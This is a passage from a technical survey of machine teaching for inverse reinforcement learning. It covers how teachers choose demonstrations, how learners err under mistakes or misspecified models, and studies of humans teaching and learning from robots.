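If some action b is better than a, its term grows without limit as α increases, so the probability of a falls to zero. If no action is better, the terms for worse actions go to zero and the probability approaches 1/m, where m is the number of actions tied for best. In the limit, a reward has nonzero likelihood exactly when the demonstrated action is among the best under that reward.

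In the five-state example, a learner that considers silver and gold both worth 2 computes a Q-value of 16.2 for the teacher's action in state 1 and 18 for the alternative. The demonstrated action then has a probability of 14% at α = 1 and 0.01% at α = 5.

Maximum-likelihood IRL uses the same formula, so the same argument applies. For the third algorithm, policy matching, Brown and Niekum rely on a proof by Melo, Lopes and Ferreira that it has the same solutions as Bayesian IRL. Larian and colleagues take the same limit to turn other types of feedback into half-space constraints.

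The factor 1/m means that these learners infer slightly more than the assumption requires. With four actions, a constant reward gives each demonstrated pair a probability of 1/4, while a reward that makes the demonstrated action uniquely best gives it a probability of 1. A maximum-likelihood learner therefore prefers the more informative reward.

The proof has a gap when the demonstrations are single state-action pairs, because SCOT's constraints assume that the agent follows the teacher's policy after its first action, and the Bayesian learner's Q* does not. In the six-cell grid, SCOT treats the pair "top right cell, down" as sufficient. But if white cells are worth 1 and the grey cell −5, the best plan is to stay on white cells forever, and moving down is as good a first action as pushing against either wall. The pair then has probability 1/3, so the learner cannot rule out this reward,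 under which it would never finish.

Showing the rest of the route solves this, because the last move ends the episode and would be a mistake under that reward. Any complete route in a deterministic environment works the same way. If every action on the route is optimal under a candidate reward, the teacher's return from each state along it is the highest achievable under that reward. The learner's inequality Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) then implies the half-space constraint that SCOT counted.

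### What one mistake does

A half-space learner never drops a constraint, so a single teaching error can mislead it permanently. Suppose the true weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −10) and the learner has seen the correct route from the top right cell. The teacher then mistakenly pushes against the wall once before going down. The learner infers that w0 ≥ 0. It already knew that w0 ≤ 0, so it concludes that w0 = 0 and white cells have zero reward.

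This excludes the true weights, and no later demonstration can restore them. As with tied actions, the volume method would show no remaining uncertainty. If the teacher also mistakenly takes the shortcut through grey, the only reward consistent with the demonstrations is zero everywhere.

With a finite α, the learner can recover from the slip. Pushing against the wall is worth 0.59 less than the correct move under the true weights, so the slip is 0.55 times as likely as the correct move at α = 1 and 0.003 times as likely at α = 10. The true reward becomes less credible but is not ruled out, and further correct demonstrations can restore its credibility. But because no single demonstration rules out a reward completely, repeating a demonstration now adds evidence, and SCOT's stopping rule no longer guarantees that the learner has finished learning.

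### Features the learner cannot see

A human driver may judge a road by features that a self-driving car's distance sensors and cameras do not detect. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that observes Aφ(s) instead of the true features φ(s). The matrix A, which they call the learner's worldview, might, for example, drop some features. The learner looks for a policy whose feature counts, as observed through A, match the teacher's.

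Two policies look the same to this learner if the difference v between their feature counts satisfies Av = 0. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the most that such a difference can matter:

ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w*·v over vectors v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Because w* is scaled to length 1, the risk lies between 0 and 1. If A drops some features, the risk is the length of the vector of weights that w* gives those features. For example, if w* = (0.6, 0.8) and the learner sees only the first feature, the risk is 0.8.

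The risk limits how much return the learner can lose. If its visible feature counts come within ε of the teacher's, then

|w*·(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) × diam,

where π_T and π_L are the two policies and diam is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. The proof splits the difference in feature counts into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part has a length of at most ε/σ(A), where σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a visible direction. The invisible part can be as long as diam, and the risk limits what each unit of it costs.

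Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes to the right end and alternates between the last two cells. The mirror-image policy goes to the left end and visits the middle cell equally often, so the learner may adopt it instead. The returns below use γ = 0.9 and unscaled rewards.

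| Demonstrated policy | Its return | Return of its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: alternates between cells 4 and 5 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Poorer: alternates between cells 3 and 4 | 2.09 | −2.09 |

In each case, the mirror image is the only other deterministic policy that matches the demonstration. A teacher that wants the best worst-case return should therefore demonstrate the poorer policy. This helps only in the worst case, because a learner that picks randomly between the two matching policies averages zero whichever policy the teacher demonstrates. No demonstration in this environment can guarantee a positive return, because every policy has a mirror image with the opposite return.

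The remedy is to teach features as well. This could mean installing a sensor on a machine or pointing out something a person had overlooked. If the teacher could add any feature, it would add w*·φ(s), which amounts to telling the learner the reward. Haug and colleagues therefore give the teacher a fixed list of features. In each round of their greedy algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher teaches the feature that reduces the risk most, and the learner then fits a new policy to the demonstrations.

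In the five-cell example, the risk starts at its maximum of 1 because the one visible cell has a reward of zero. If each feature on the list identifies one cell, the greedy teacher first picks one of the two end cells, which lowers the risk to 0.77, and then the other, which lowers it to 0.45. But the learner can already distinguish the optimal policy from its mirror image after the first step, so a high risk doesn't always mean a large loss. Haug and colleagues also found their bound overly cautious in experiments.

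They also prove that, whenever the risk is positive, the teacher's optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment that set has flat faces and corners, so the result can fail. For instance, once the learner can see cell 5, a reward for cell 5 alone makes the teacher's policy optimal, although the risk is still 0.77.

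Haug and colleagues compared ways of choosing features on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, with 100 true features and a list of 70 random features to teach. TRGREEDY did significantly better than random choice. Simulating the learner's training with each available feature and picking the one that led to the best performance did slightly better than TRGREEDY. But the simulations took far longer to run and required the learner's algorithm, whereas TRGREEDY requires only information about which differences the learner cannot detect. On smaller grids with a few large rewards and obstacles, TRGREEDY usually taught one of those first.

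### Learners with their own limits

A learner may see every feature and still be unable or unwilling to do what the teacher does. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, give the example of a robot that shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. Their simplest learner has hard limits and, among the policies that respect them, picks the one whose feature counts are closest to the teacher's.

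A learner with limits the teacher lacks can do poorly by imitating the teacher as closely as possible. Suppose stars are worth 1 and pluses 0.9, and the teacher can collect any mixture with a total discounted count of up to 10. The optimal policy collects only stars, giving feature counts of (10, 0). If the learner's star count can be at most 1, it gets closest to the teacher with (1, 0), ignoring the pluses because the teacher collected none, and its return is 1. If the teacher instead demonstrates (1, 9), the learner can match it exactly and earn 9.1.

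A teacher that knows the limits therefore solves

maximise w*·μ(π) over policies π that the learner's limits allow,

and demonstrates the solution. If the limits are linear, this is a linear program. The learner never does worse than it would after seeing the optimal policy, because that demonstration also leads it to some policy within its limits, and the teacher has chosen the best of these.

Soft limits make the problem harder because the learner trades off matching the demonstration against satisfying its own preferences, and the teacher has to predict its compromise. Tschiatschek and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another, where the teacher chooses the teaching policy that maximises the true return of the policy the learner will adopt in response. They replace the inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy, then search by gradient methods. The search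 may miss the best answer, so they start it from two points and keep the better result.

The tests of this teacher used ten random 10-by-10 grids with stars, pluses and dots worth 0.2. Green markers were in or next to the cells with stars, and yellow markers were one or two cells from the pluses. Each learner in the table avoids everything listed in its own row and the rows above.

| What the learner avoids | Return if the teacher ignores this | Return if the teacher allows for it |
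|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green markers up to one cell away | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Green two cells away, yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Yellow one cell away | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Yellow two cells away | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The second learner's return of 7.20 is nine tenths of 8.00, which is consistent with the learner having switched from stars to pluses. The ordinary teacher's demonstrations are useless to this learner, even though they are optimal and the learner objects to only some of the cells.

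If the teacher doesn't know the learner's limits and receives no feedback, it generally cannot do better than to ignore them. With feedback, it can learn about the limits from each imperfect imitation. In the star example, the teacher shows (10, 0) and the learner responds with (1, 0). If the learner has hard, convex limits and always picks the closest allowed point, no allowed point can be on the (10, 0) side of the boundary that passes through (1, 0) at right angles to the line between the two points. The star count therefore cannot exceed 1, and the teacher's next demonstration is (1, 9).

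One of Tschiatschek and colleagues' adaptive teachers repeats this step until the learner's feature counts are within ε of the demonstration's, at which point the learner's return is within ε of the best its limits allow. This can take many rounds, and the bound on their number grows as m^d for m linear limits and d reward features. Their other adaptive teacher starts from the learner's current feature counts and aims a little further in the direction of w*. The learner's return rises in every round, provided that some policy achieves the feature counts the teacher aims for. In experiments, both teachers performed nearly as well as one that knew the limits from the start, and better than a cautious teacher that assumed the learner had all the preferences in the table.

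### One class, different dynamics

Lopes and Melo ask when one set of demonstrations can teach two learners whose actions have different effects. Learner A acts in the five-state example. Learner B is identical except that action a in state 1 works only with probability p and otherwise leaves the learner there. Both should value gold at 2 and silver at 1.

For B, persisting with action a until it works has a value of

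2γ²p / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))),

while action b has a value of γ/(1 − γ). Action a is therefore better when p > (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.111 for γ = 0.9. Lopes and Melo print a threshold of 0.139 at this discount, because their formula leaves out the one-step delay before B reaches the silver.

If p is 0.5, action a is worth 14.7 to learner B and action b is worth 9. Both learners should go for gold, and the demonstrations "a in state 1" and "b in state 2" work for both. If p is 0.05, action a is worth only 5.6 to B. B then loses 3.4 if the teacher shows a in state 1, and A loses 7.2 if the teacher shows b. Leaving state 1 out doesn't help, since both learners would then be indifferent there.

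Lopes and Melo conclude that shared teaching is possible if and only if the learners have the same optimal policy under the true reward. A shared policy is enough, because the teacher can demonstrate all of it, but it is not always necessary. They argue in their proof that a learner must be indifferent in any state the teacher leaves out, but demonstrations in other states can determine what the learner should do there.

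Suppose that in room 1 the left door leads learner A to gold and learner B to silver, and the right door does the reverse. In room 2 the doors work the same way for both. One demonstration of going to the gold in room 2 teaches both learners that gold is better, so each can choose the correct door in room 1 even though their optimal policies differ. The argument supports only a narrower claim, that the teacher cannot show the whole class a state where the learners' best actions differ. Learners A and B have no other state that could reveal the value of silver, so the conclusion holds for them.

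Lopes and Melo's algorithm shows the class every demonstration that suits both learners and gives each learner the rest separately. They measure effort as the number of demonstrated states divided by the number of states in the environment. On random environments, the algorithm reduced effort from 1.67 to 1.17 compared with teaching each learner alone, with no loss of return. In a model of teaching people to brush their teeth, where one learner could not hold two objects at once, effort fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. For two-digit addition it didn't fall, because one learner could remember the carried digit and the other had to write it down.

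They also bound the difference between the two learners' returns when both follow the same policy. The bound grows in proportion to the difference in their transition probabilities. It compares the learners with each other, so it does not show how far learner B falls short of its own best policy.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

The learner can also be wrong about the teacher. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors a learner can make about the demonstrator and still infer an acceptable reward. They assume the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy, so more data cannot correct the errors.

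A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't allow for errors of this kind. It takes the demonstrator's actions to be exactly the optimal ones, so from any error it infers a reward with different optimal actions. The half-space learner makes this assumption, and the slip in the six-cell grid shows the result.

A learner that uses the softmax formula can have the wrong α and still rank all policies correctly. Doubling α while halving every reward leaves αQ* unchanged, so the error affects only the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong α is the only error that preserves the ranking. If the learner needs only the right optimal policy, it succeeds with any demonstrator whose most frequent action in each state is optimal, because it treats that action as the best. Maximum-entropy learners can likewise be wrong about how much randomness the demonstrator prefers.

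Even a small error about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can badly mislead any of these learners. For any potential function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the learner cannot rule out such terms, however large they are. Suppose the learner believes that γ is 0.91 when it is 0.90. A term that it considers harmless then effectively adds 0.01 × Φ(s′) to the true reward. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, this adds 10, five times the value of gold in the earlier examples. Skalse and Abate show that, however small the mistake about γ, no error bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

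This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and a learner with a few fixed features is usually affected much less. In the six-cell grid, the main constraint is w1 ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w0. If the learner believes that γ is 0.89 instead of 0.90, the factor in parentheses falls from 2.539 to 2.497, or less than 2%. With only two weights, the reward cannot contain large terms that cancel out. Skalse and Abate also show that small changes in the observed policy can cause large errors, but their proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the demonstrator acts almost at random.

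### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

A learner can keep its constraints and still allow for mistakes if it knows how bad they might be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attach an allowance ε_k to each demonstrator k. The learner keeps a reward r only if

r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every achievable d.

Here d lists the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair, and d_k is the list for demonstrator k. An allowance of zero restores the usual requirement that the demonstrator be optimal. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any positive allowance by shrinking them.

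Each demonstrator adds constraints, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. If the allowances are correct, the true reward stays in the set. Kim and colleagues prove two limits on how suboptimal the best policy can look under the remaining rewards. One limit is small when the demonstrators' allowances are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy.

The other does not need a good demonstrator. It requires that, under every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's loss would exceed its allowance, and that the allowances be close to the demonstrators' actual losses. A learner can therefore learn a lot from a poor demonstrator if it knows how poor the demonstrator is.

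The test used 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the others. The table shows how suboptimal the best policy looked under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved with the extra demonstrators because it fits one reward to their pooled behaviour, most of which doesn't use the portals. In a test with a small language model, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The reward learned with allowances was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

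The method still has to choose among the remaining rewards, which always include a constant reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. Setting the allowances is harder. If an allowance is too small, it can exclude the true reward, as a hard constraint does when a demonstrator makes a mistake, and if it is too large, the demonstration rules out very little. When the right values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous allowances and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

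## Learners who know they are being taught, and people as teachers and learners

A half-space learner draws the same conclusion from a demonstration whether the teacher chose it carefully or at random. A learner who knows that a good teacher chose the demonstration can infer more, because it can assign lower probability to rewards that a good teacher would have taught with a different demonstration.

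Suppose a teacher in the six-cell grid shows one demonstration, the route from the bottom middle cell along the bottom row. A half-space learner concludes that white cells have a reward of zero or less and that grey is at least as bad as white. The true weights could still be (−1, −10), but a teacher with those weights would have done better to start from the top right cell, because the detour from there teaches the whole policy in one demonstration. The same is true for any weights that make grey more than 2.539 times as bad as white.

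With weights of (−1, −2), the teacher would cut through grey from the top right cell and need two demonstrations to teach its policy. The route along the bottom row is a sensible choice for one of them. A learner that trusts the teacher's choice can therefore conclude that grey is between 1 and 2.539 times as bad as white, which narrows the remaining wedge of directions from 45° to 23.5°.

### BIO-IRL

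Brown and Niekum built this inference into an algorithm called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL, or BIO-IRL. Ordinary Bayesian IRL scores a candidate reward R by how probable it makes the demonstrated actions. BIO-IRL multiplies that score by a second factor:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

The product runs over the state-action pairs in D. The information gap, infoGap, compares D with what a good teacher of R would have shown, and λ is the learner's confidence that the teacher chose well. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL.

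If D contains m trajectories, the algorithm computes the gap as follows:

1. Find the optimal policy for R and the constraints that define its BEC.
2. Run SCOT as if R were the teacher's reward, and keep the first m trajectories.
3. Score D, and separately SCOT's trajectories, by how closely their constraints match those of the policy.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

The scores compare constraints by angle. Each constraint has a unit vector perpendicular to its boundary, and two such vectors x and y have a similarity of 1 − arccos(x·y)/π, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The algorithm pairs each constraint from the demonstrations with the closest unused constraint of the policy, adds up the similarities, and divides by the number of policy constraints.

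In the six-cell grid, the policy for (−1, −10) has the constraints w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0. The route along the bottom row matches w0 ≤ 0 exactly. Its other constraint, w1 ≤ w0, is 23.5° away from the policy's, so their similarity is 0.869. The route's score is the average of the two similarities, 0.935. SCOT's choice scores 1, which is 0.065 more. With λ = 100, a value that Brown and Niekum used, this gap multiplies the likelihood by about 0.0015. With λ = 1, the factor is 0.94, so the gap barely matters.

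For weights of (−1, −2), the gap depends on how SCOT breaks a tie between the route along the bottom row and the shortcut from the top right, which each cover one of the policy's two constraints. If SCOT starts with the bottom row, the gap is zero. If it starts with the shortcut, the teacher's demonstration scores 0.940 and SCOT's scores 0.891. The algorithm takes the absolute difference, so it counts the gap of 0.049 against the reward even though the teacher did better than expected. Counting only shortfalls would fix this.

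Brown and Niekum's example is a chain of states in three colours, with two actions in each state. Several policies are consistent with a single demonstrated trajectory, and Bayesian IRL gives the same likelihood to every reward under which one of them is optimal. BIO-IRL favours the rewards that make orange and black equally good and both better than white. If black had been the best colour, an informative teacher would have started in the leftmost state and moved right to the other end.

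Brown and Niekum then tested BIO-IRL on a ball-sorting task. A ball starts somewhere on a table and has to go into one of four bins at the corners. The paper's main text mentions 25 starting positions, but its appendix describes a six-by-six grid, which has 36. They drew 50 random sets of preferences over the bins and the table, used SCOT to choose demonstrations for each set, and gave the demonstrations one at a time to a BIO-IRL learner and an ordinary Bayesian learner. The BIO-IRL learner needed fewer demonstrations to reach a good policy.

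The conditions were ideal for BIO-IRL because SCOT chose the demonstrations and the learner also used SCOT to judge them, so the learner's model of its teacher was exactly right. The test gives no evidence about teachers who choose well by some other standard or don't choose at all.

### How people demonstrate when they teach

People do change their behaviour when they mean to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled the change and tested it in two experiments. Their model starts with a person who is simply doing a task and usually, but not always, picks the best action. An observer who expects this behaviour uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each reward R is after seeing a trajectory j. A teacher then picks trajectories according to how well they would inform that observer:

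P_show(j | R) = P_observe(R | j)^α / Σ P_observe(R | j′)^α

The sum runs over all trajectories j′ that the teacher considers. With α = 0 the teacher picks a trajectory at random, with α = 1 it picks in proportion to the observer's belief in the true reward, and with a very large α it always picks the most informative trajectory.

Suppose there are two goals, X and Y, and two equally short routes to X: an ambiguous one that starts out towards Y and a clear one that doesn't. Someone who wants X takes each route half the time. Someone who wants Y mistakenly takes the ambiguous route to X 5% of the time and the clear route 1% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the observer is 91% sure of X after seeing the ambiguous route and 98% sure after seeing the clear one. A teacher with α = 1 takes the clear route only 1.08 times as often as the ambiguous one, while a teacher with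 α = 20 takes it 4.5 times as often.

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals and 60 online participants, one of whom Ho and colleagues excluded. Everyone knew which goal held the reward. Some participants just did the task and earned a bonus for reaching that goal. Others taught, and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, the model predicted which way a teacher would approach. In up to three trials per goal, teachers approached that way 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. Teachers also swerved more often on the way to the third goal (0.83 times against 0.26), which the model had not predicted.

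In the second experiment, with another 60 people and two exclusions, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. The teachers knew that another person would watch them and apply the lesson on a different grid. Compared with people who were just doing the task, they visited a wider variety of coloured tiles and chose coloured tiles over plain ones more often. They went back over the same squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

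Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded trajectories to a maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' trajectories than from those of people who were only doing the task.

However, the loops would mislead a stricter learner, such as a half-space learner that discounts later rewards. It would treat every extra step on a safe tile as proof that staying is at least as good as heading for the goal, and infer that the tile has a positive reward. Ho and colleagues' algorithm avoided this inference because it allows for imperfect choices and because they did not let it assign positive rewards to the tiles.

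### When the teacher was not selective

A learner that assumes the teacher chose the demonstration deliberately can be misled if it was chosen by chance. Suppose the weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −10) and the teacher happened to start from the bottom middle cell. The learner concludes that grey is at most 2.539 times as bad as white, so it takes the shortcut from the top right cell and loses 6.71. A half-space learner may make the same mistake after that demonstration, but it has not ruled out the true weights.

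Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two kinds of error. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses grass and pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show this. Suppose the robot initially thinks grass is as likely to be allowed as not, and then sees the person walk on the pavement. A robot that expects ordinary walking now gives grass a one in three chance of being allowed, while a robot that expects teaching rules it out.

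They prove that, of the two mismatches, expecting teaching from someone who is just doing the task is never the better one. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, expects doing) ≥ U(doing, expects doing) ≥ U(doing, expects teaching),

where each bracket gives what the person does and then what the robot expects. The proof takes one step per inequality. The first and last hold because a robot that correctly expects the person's behaviour responds to it as well as possible. The middle one holds because Milli and Dragan define teaching as behaviour that helps a robot that expects doing at least as much as ordinary behaviour would.

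The theorem still implies that a robot that expects teaching should do better when people teach. Milli and Dragan found no such advantage in the data from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected doing was slightly more accurate, though not significantly. The teaching model fitted those people better overall, but it was the better fit for only 70.0% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, still higher than the other robot's. Differences between people therefore explain only part of the result.

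A more accurate model of the teacher doesn't necessarily help either. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which one model predicts demonstrations better than another but identifies the hidden reward less well. It predicts better on demonstrations that make the reward obvious anyway, and worse on ambiguous ones, where the reward is hard to infer. These results are a reason for caution about using BIO-IRL with human teachers. If λ is large, the learner relies heavily on a particular theory of how teachers choose demonstrations, and even people who are trying to teach may not follow it.

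### Can people choose well?

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people to teach better instead of making the robot infer more from what they do. Cakmak and Lopes had tried this in 2012 on their four navigation tasks, with 80 online participants. Ten people did each task without advice and ten with it. Clicking on a square drew the best route from it, so participants chose only where to start and could not demonstrate a wrong move. In the first two tasks, people gave a single demonstration. In the other two, they could give several but had to use as few as possible.

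Everyone was told to choose the most informative paths. The advised group was also told that an informative path should show all the types of terrain and start where other routes are also good options. The advice was the same for all four tasks. The table shows how many people taught optimally and the average share of possible weights that their demonstrations did not rule out.

| Task | Optimal, no advice | Optimal, advice | Weights left, no advice | Weights left, advice | Weights left by the algorithm | p-value for the difference in weights left |
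|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | below 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | 0.06 |

In total, 5 of the 40 people without advice taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 with it. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Each task had only ten people per group, so the evidence for any single task is weaker. Cakmak and Lopes write that Task 3 was the one with a significant reduction in the remaining weights, but their table shows it for Task 2, and the test statistics agree with the table.

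The people who taught well without advice seem to have understood what they were doing. One reported trying to include as many crossroads as possible. Other people assumed that the longest path must be the most informative, started too close to the goal, or gave too few demonstrations. Advice did not eliminate these mistakes, and more than half of the advised group still taught suboptimally. But advice takes almost no effort to give, and people can follow it without knowing the reward's numerical values.

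Mirenzi and Admoni's analysis of teaching by comparisons explains why a well-chosen example is worth so much. A learner that writes its own question does not know the answer. If one answer would keep a share m of the remaining weights, the learner expects to gain

−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) bits,

which is never more than one. A teacher knows which weights are true. It can take any boundary that passes through them and keep whichever side rules out more, which is always at least half of the remaining weights, or one bit. The teacher gains more than one bit whenever the boundary divides those weights unevenly. This assumes that the teacher can find an example for any boundary, which a real task may not allow.

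### Robots that teach people

When a person needs to predict what a robot will do, the robot becomes the teacher and the person the learner. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose a robot's demonstrations by the size of their BECs and tested them on 162 people. Each demonstration came from a domain, a family of small maps with the same actions and reward but different layouts, rather than from a single environment. The delivery domain alone offers 25,600 demonstrations.

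In that domain, the robot earns 26 points for a delivery and loses 3 for entering mud and 1 for each action. Suppose it makes a delivery in ten actions, including a detour of two actions around some mud. A learner that knows the robot loses 1 point per action can infer that a delivery earns at least 10 points and that entering mud loses at least 2. A map with a longer detour or more mud would give a different limit on the same weights.

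The first study tested whether people learn more from demonstrations that leave a smaller BEC. The 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations in each of three domains, then predicted the robot's route on new maps. Those who saw SCOT's demonstrations, which are the most informative for an IRL learner, predicted 61% of the routes correctly, compared with 65% for moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the least informative ones. The differences were not significant, but people also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative. SCOT picks cases close to a decision boundary and leaves out everything redundant, and people may need some of the redundancy.

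In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per domain. Lee and colleagues tried scaffolding, which here means starting with demonstrations that leave a large BEC and working towards the hardest. On difficult tests, people did worse with scaffolding (34% correct) than with five highly informative demonstrations (46%). Overall performance was nearly the same when the scaffolding order was reversed. If the order makes no difference, BEC size is probably a poor measure of how hard a demonstration is for people to understand.

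Changing the maps' appearance worked better. Lee and colleagues removed mud that did not affect the robot's route and made consecutive maps look as similar as possible, so that any difference in behaviour had a visible cause. This raised scores on difficult tests from 31% to 45%. An IRL algorithm that uses only feature counts would not benefit from the visual similarity.

BEC size did predict which routes people would find hard to guess. If many different weights lead to the same route, someone with only a rough idea of the reward can still predict that route. Across both studies, people correctly predicted 89% of routes on easy tests, 68% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones.

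Part of the problem may be that people compare the robot's route with different alternatives from those in the standard constraints, which change one action and then return to the robot's policy. Some of these routes make no sense as plans, such as avoiding one patch of mud and then driving through the next. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces them with the routes a person would expect given what they have seen so far. Someone who has watched the robot make a short detour around mud may expect it to make a detour of four extra actions as well. If driving through mud is only as bad as taking three extra actions, the robot drives straight through, and the person, surprised, learns that mud is less bad than they thought.

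To find such surprises, the method samples weights that the person might believe, works out the route each would predict, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most beliefs. The constraint compares complete routes from the same start:

w·(μ(robot's route) − μ(expected route)) ≥ 0.

The study recruited 216 people and removed four as outliers. With this method, people predicted 44% of the routes correctly on hard tests, up from 37% with the earlier method. On easy tests, they got 83% right, down from 90%. Overall scores did not differ significantly, and people reported more mental effort with this method. Introducing the reward features gradually had no effect. All versions left the same final BEC, so a half-space learner would have learned the same constraints from each. The gains and losses must come from something in human learning that the BEC does not measure. The first surprises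 may have been too large for people to absorb. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* later addressed this by testing people during teaching.

Some people may not be inferring a reward at all. Lee and colleagues sorted participants' comments from the 2021 studies and found that some described weighing costs against benefits, as in IRL, while others described memorising moves. About 32% of the relevant comments described IRL-like reasoning in the study with two or three demonstrations, compared with 68% in the study with five.

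Narayan collected more systematic evidence by requiring 25 people to explain their predictions in writing. Fifteen reasoned mostly about the rewards and penalties attached to features, and only two mostly copied what they had seen. People who reasoned about rewards and penalties generally predicted the robot's routes better. This reasoning may not have caused their success, because the people who understood the task best may also have found it easiest to describe in those terms.

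Narayan's main experiment tested whether people learn more if they explain their answers or correct a wrong route. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in an earlier study. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day or so later. The groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the two tests and the control group got slightly worse, but none of the differences between groups was significant. With 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

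## What changes when the teacher can use several feedback types

A demonstration shows the learner what the teacher would do. Teachers can also react to behaviour that isn't their own, by picking the better of two trajectories, improving one that a robot has planned, or pressing an emergency stop. Each reaction is evidence about the reward, so a teacher who can use all of them has to choose the type of feedback as well as the example.

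### One rule for every feedback type

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice. To interpret it, the learner needs to know which options the teacher had and which trajectory each option stands for. Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted sum of the features along a trajectory ξ, so that its return is w·Φ(ξ). The teacher then picks option c, which stands for trajectory ξ_c, with probability

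exp(βw·Φ(ξ_c)) / Σ exp(βw·Φ(ξ_b)), summed over the options b.

The parameter β measures how reliably the teacher picks the best option, like α in Bayesian IRL. As β grows without limit, the teacher becomes perfectly rational, and the learner can infer that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as every other option:

w·(Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0.

This is a half-space constraint, and the feedback types differ only in which trajectories they compare. A comparison involves the two trajectories shown. A correction compares the robot's trajectory with the teacher's improved version, which starts in the same state. An emergency stop compares the trajectory the robot was about to follow with one in which it stays where it stopped. A demonstration compares the teacher's trajectory with every other trajectory the teacher could have shown from that start, so it produces many constraints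 at once.

To see the difference, suppose the true weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −10). The teacher then leaves the top right cell by the detour over white cells instead of the shortcut through grey.

| Feedback | What the teacher does | What the learner infers | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Takes the detour | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0 | 6.0% |
| Comparison | Prefers the detour to the shortcut | w1 ≤ 2.539w0 | 50% |
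| Correction | Removes a wasted step from a robot's detour | w0 ≤ 0 | 50% |

A single constraint always leaves half of all directions.

Larian and colleagues use this common form to extend the behavioural equivalence class (BEC) to any mixture of feedback. For a body of feedback D, the generalized BEC is

gBEC(D) = {w : w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0 for every pair in which D shows that ξ⁺ is at least as good as ξ⁻}.

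The pairs may come from one environment or several. If D consists of optimal demonstrations that cover every state, the generalized BEC equals the BEC of the teacher's policy.

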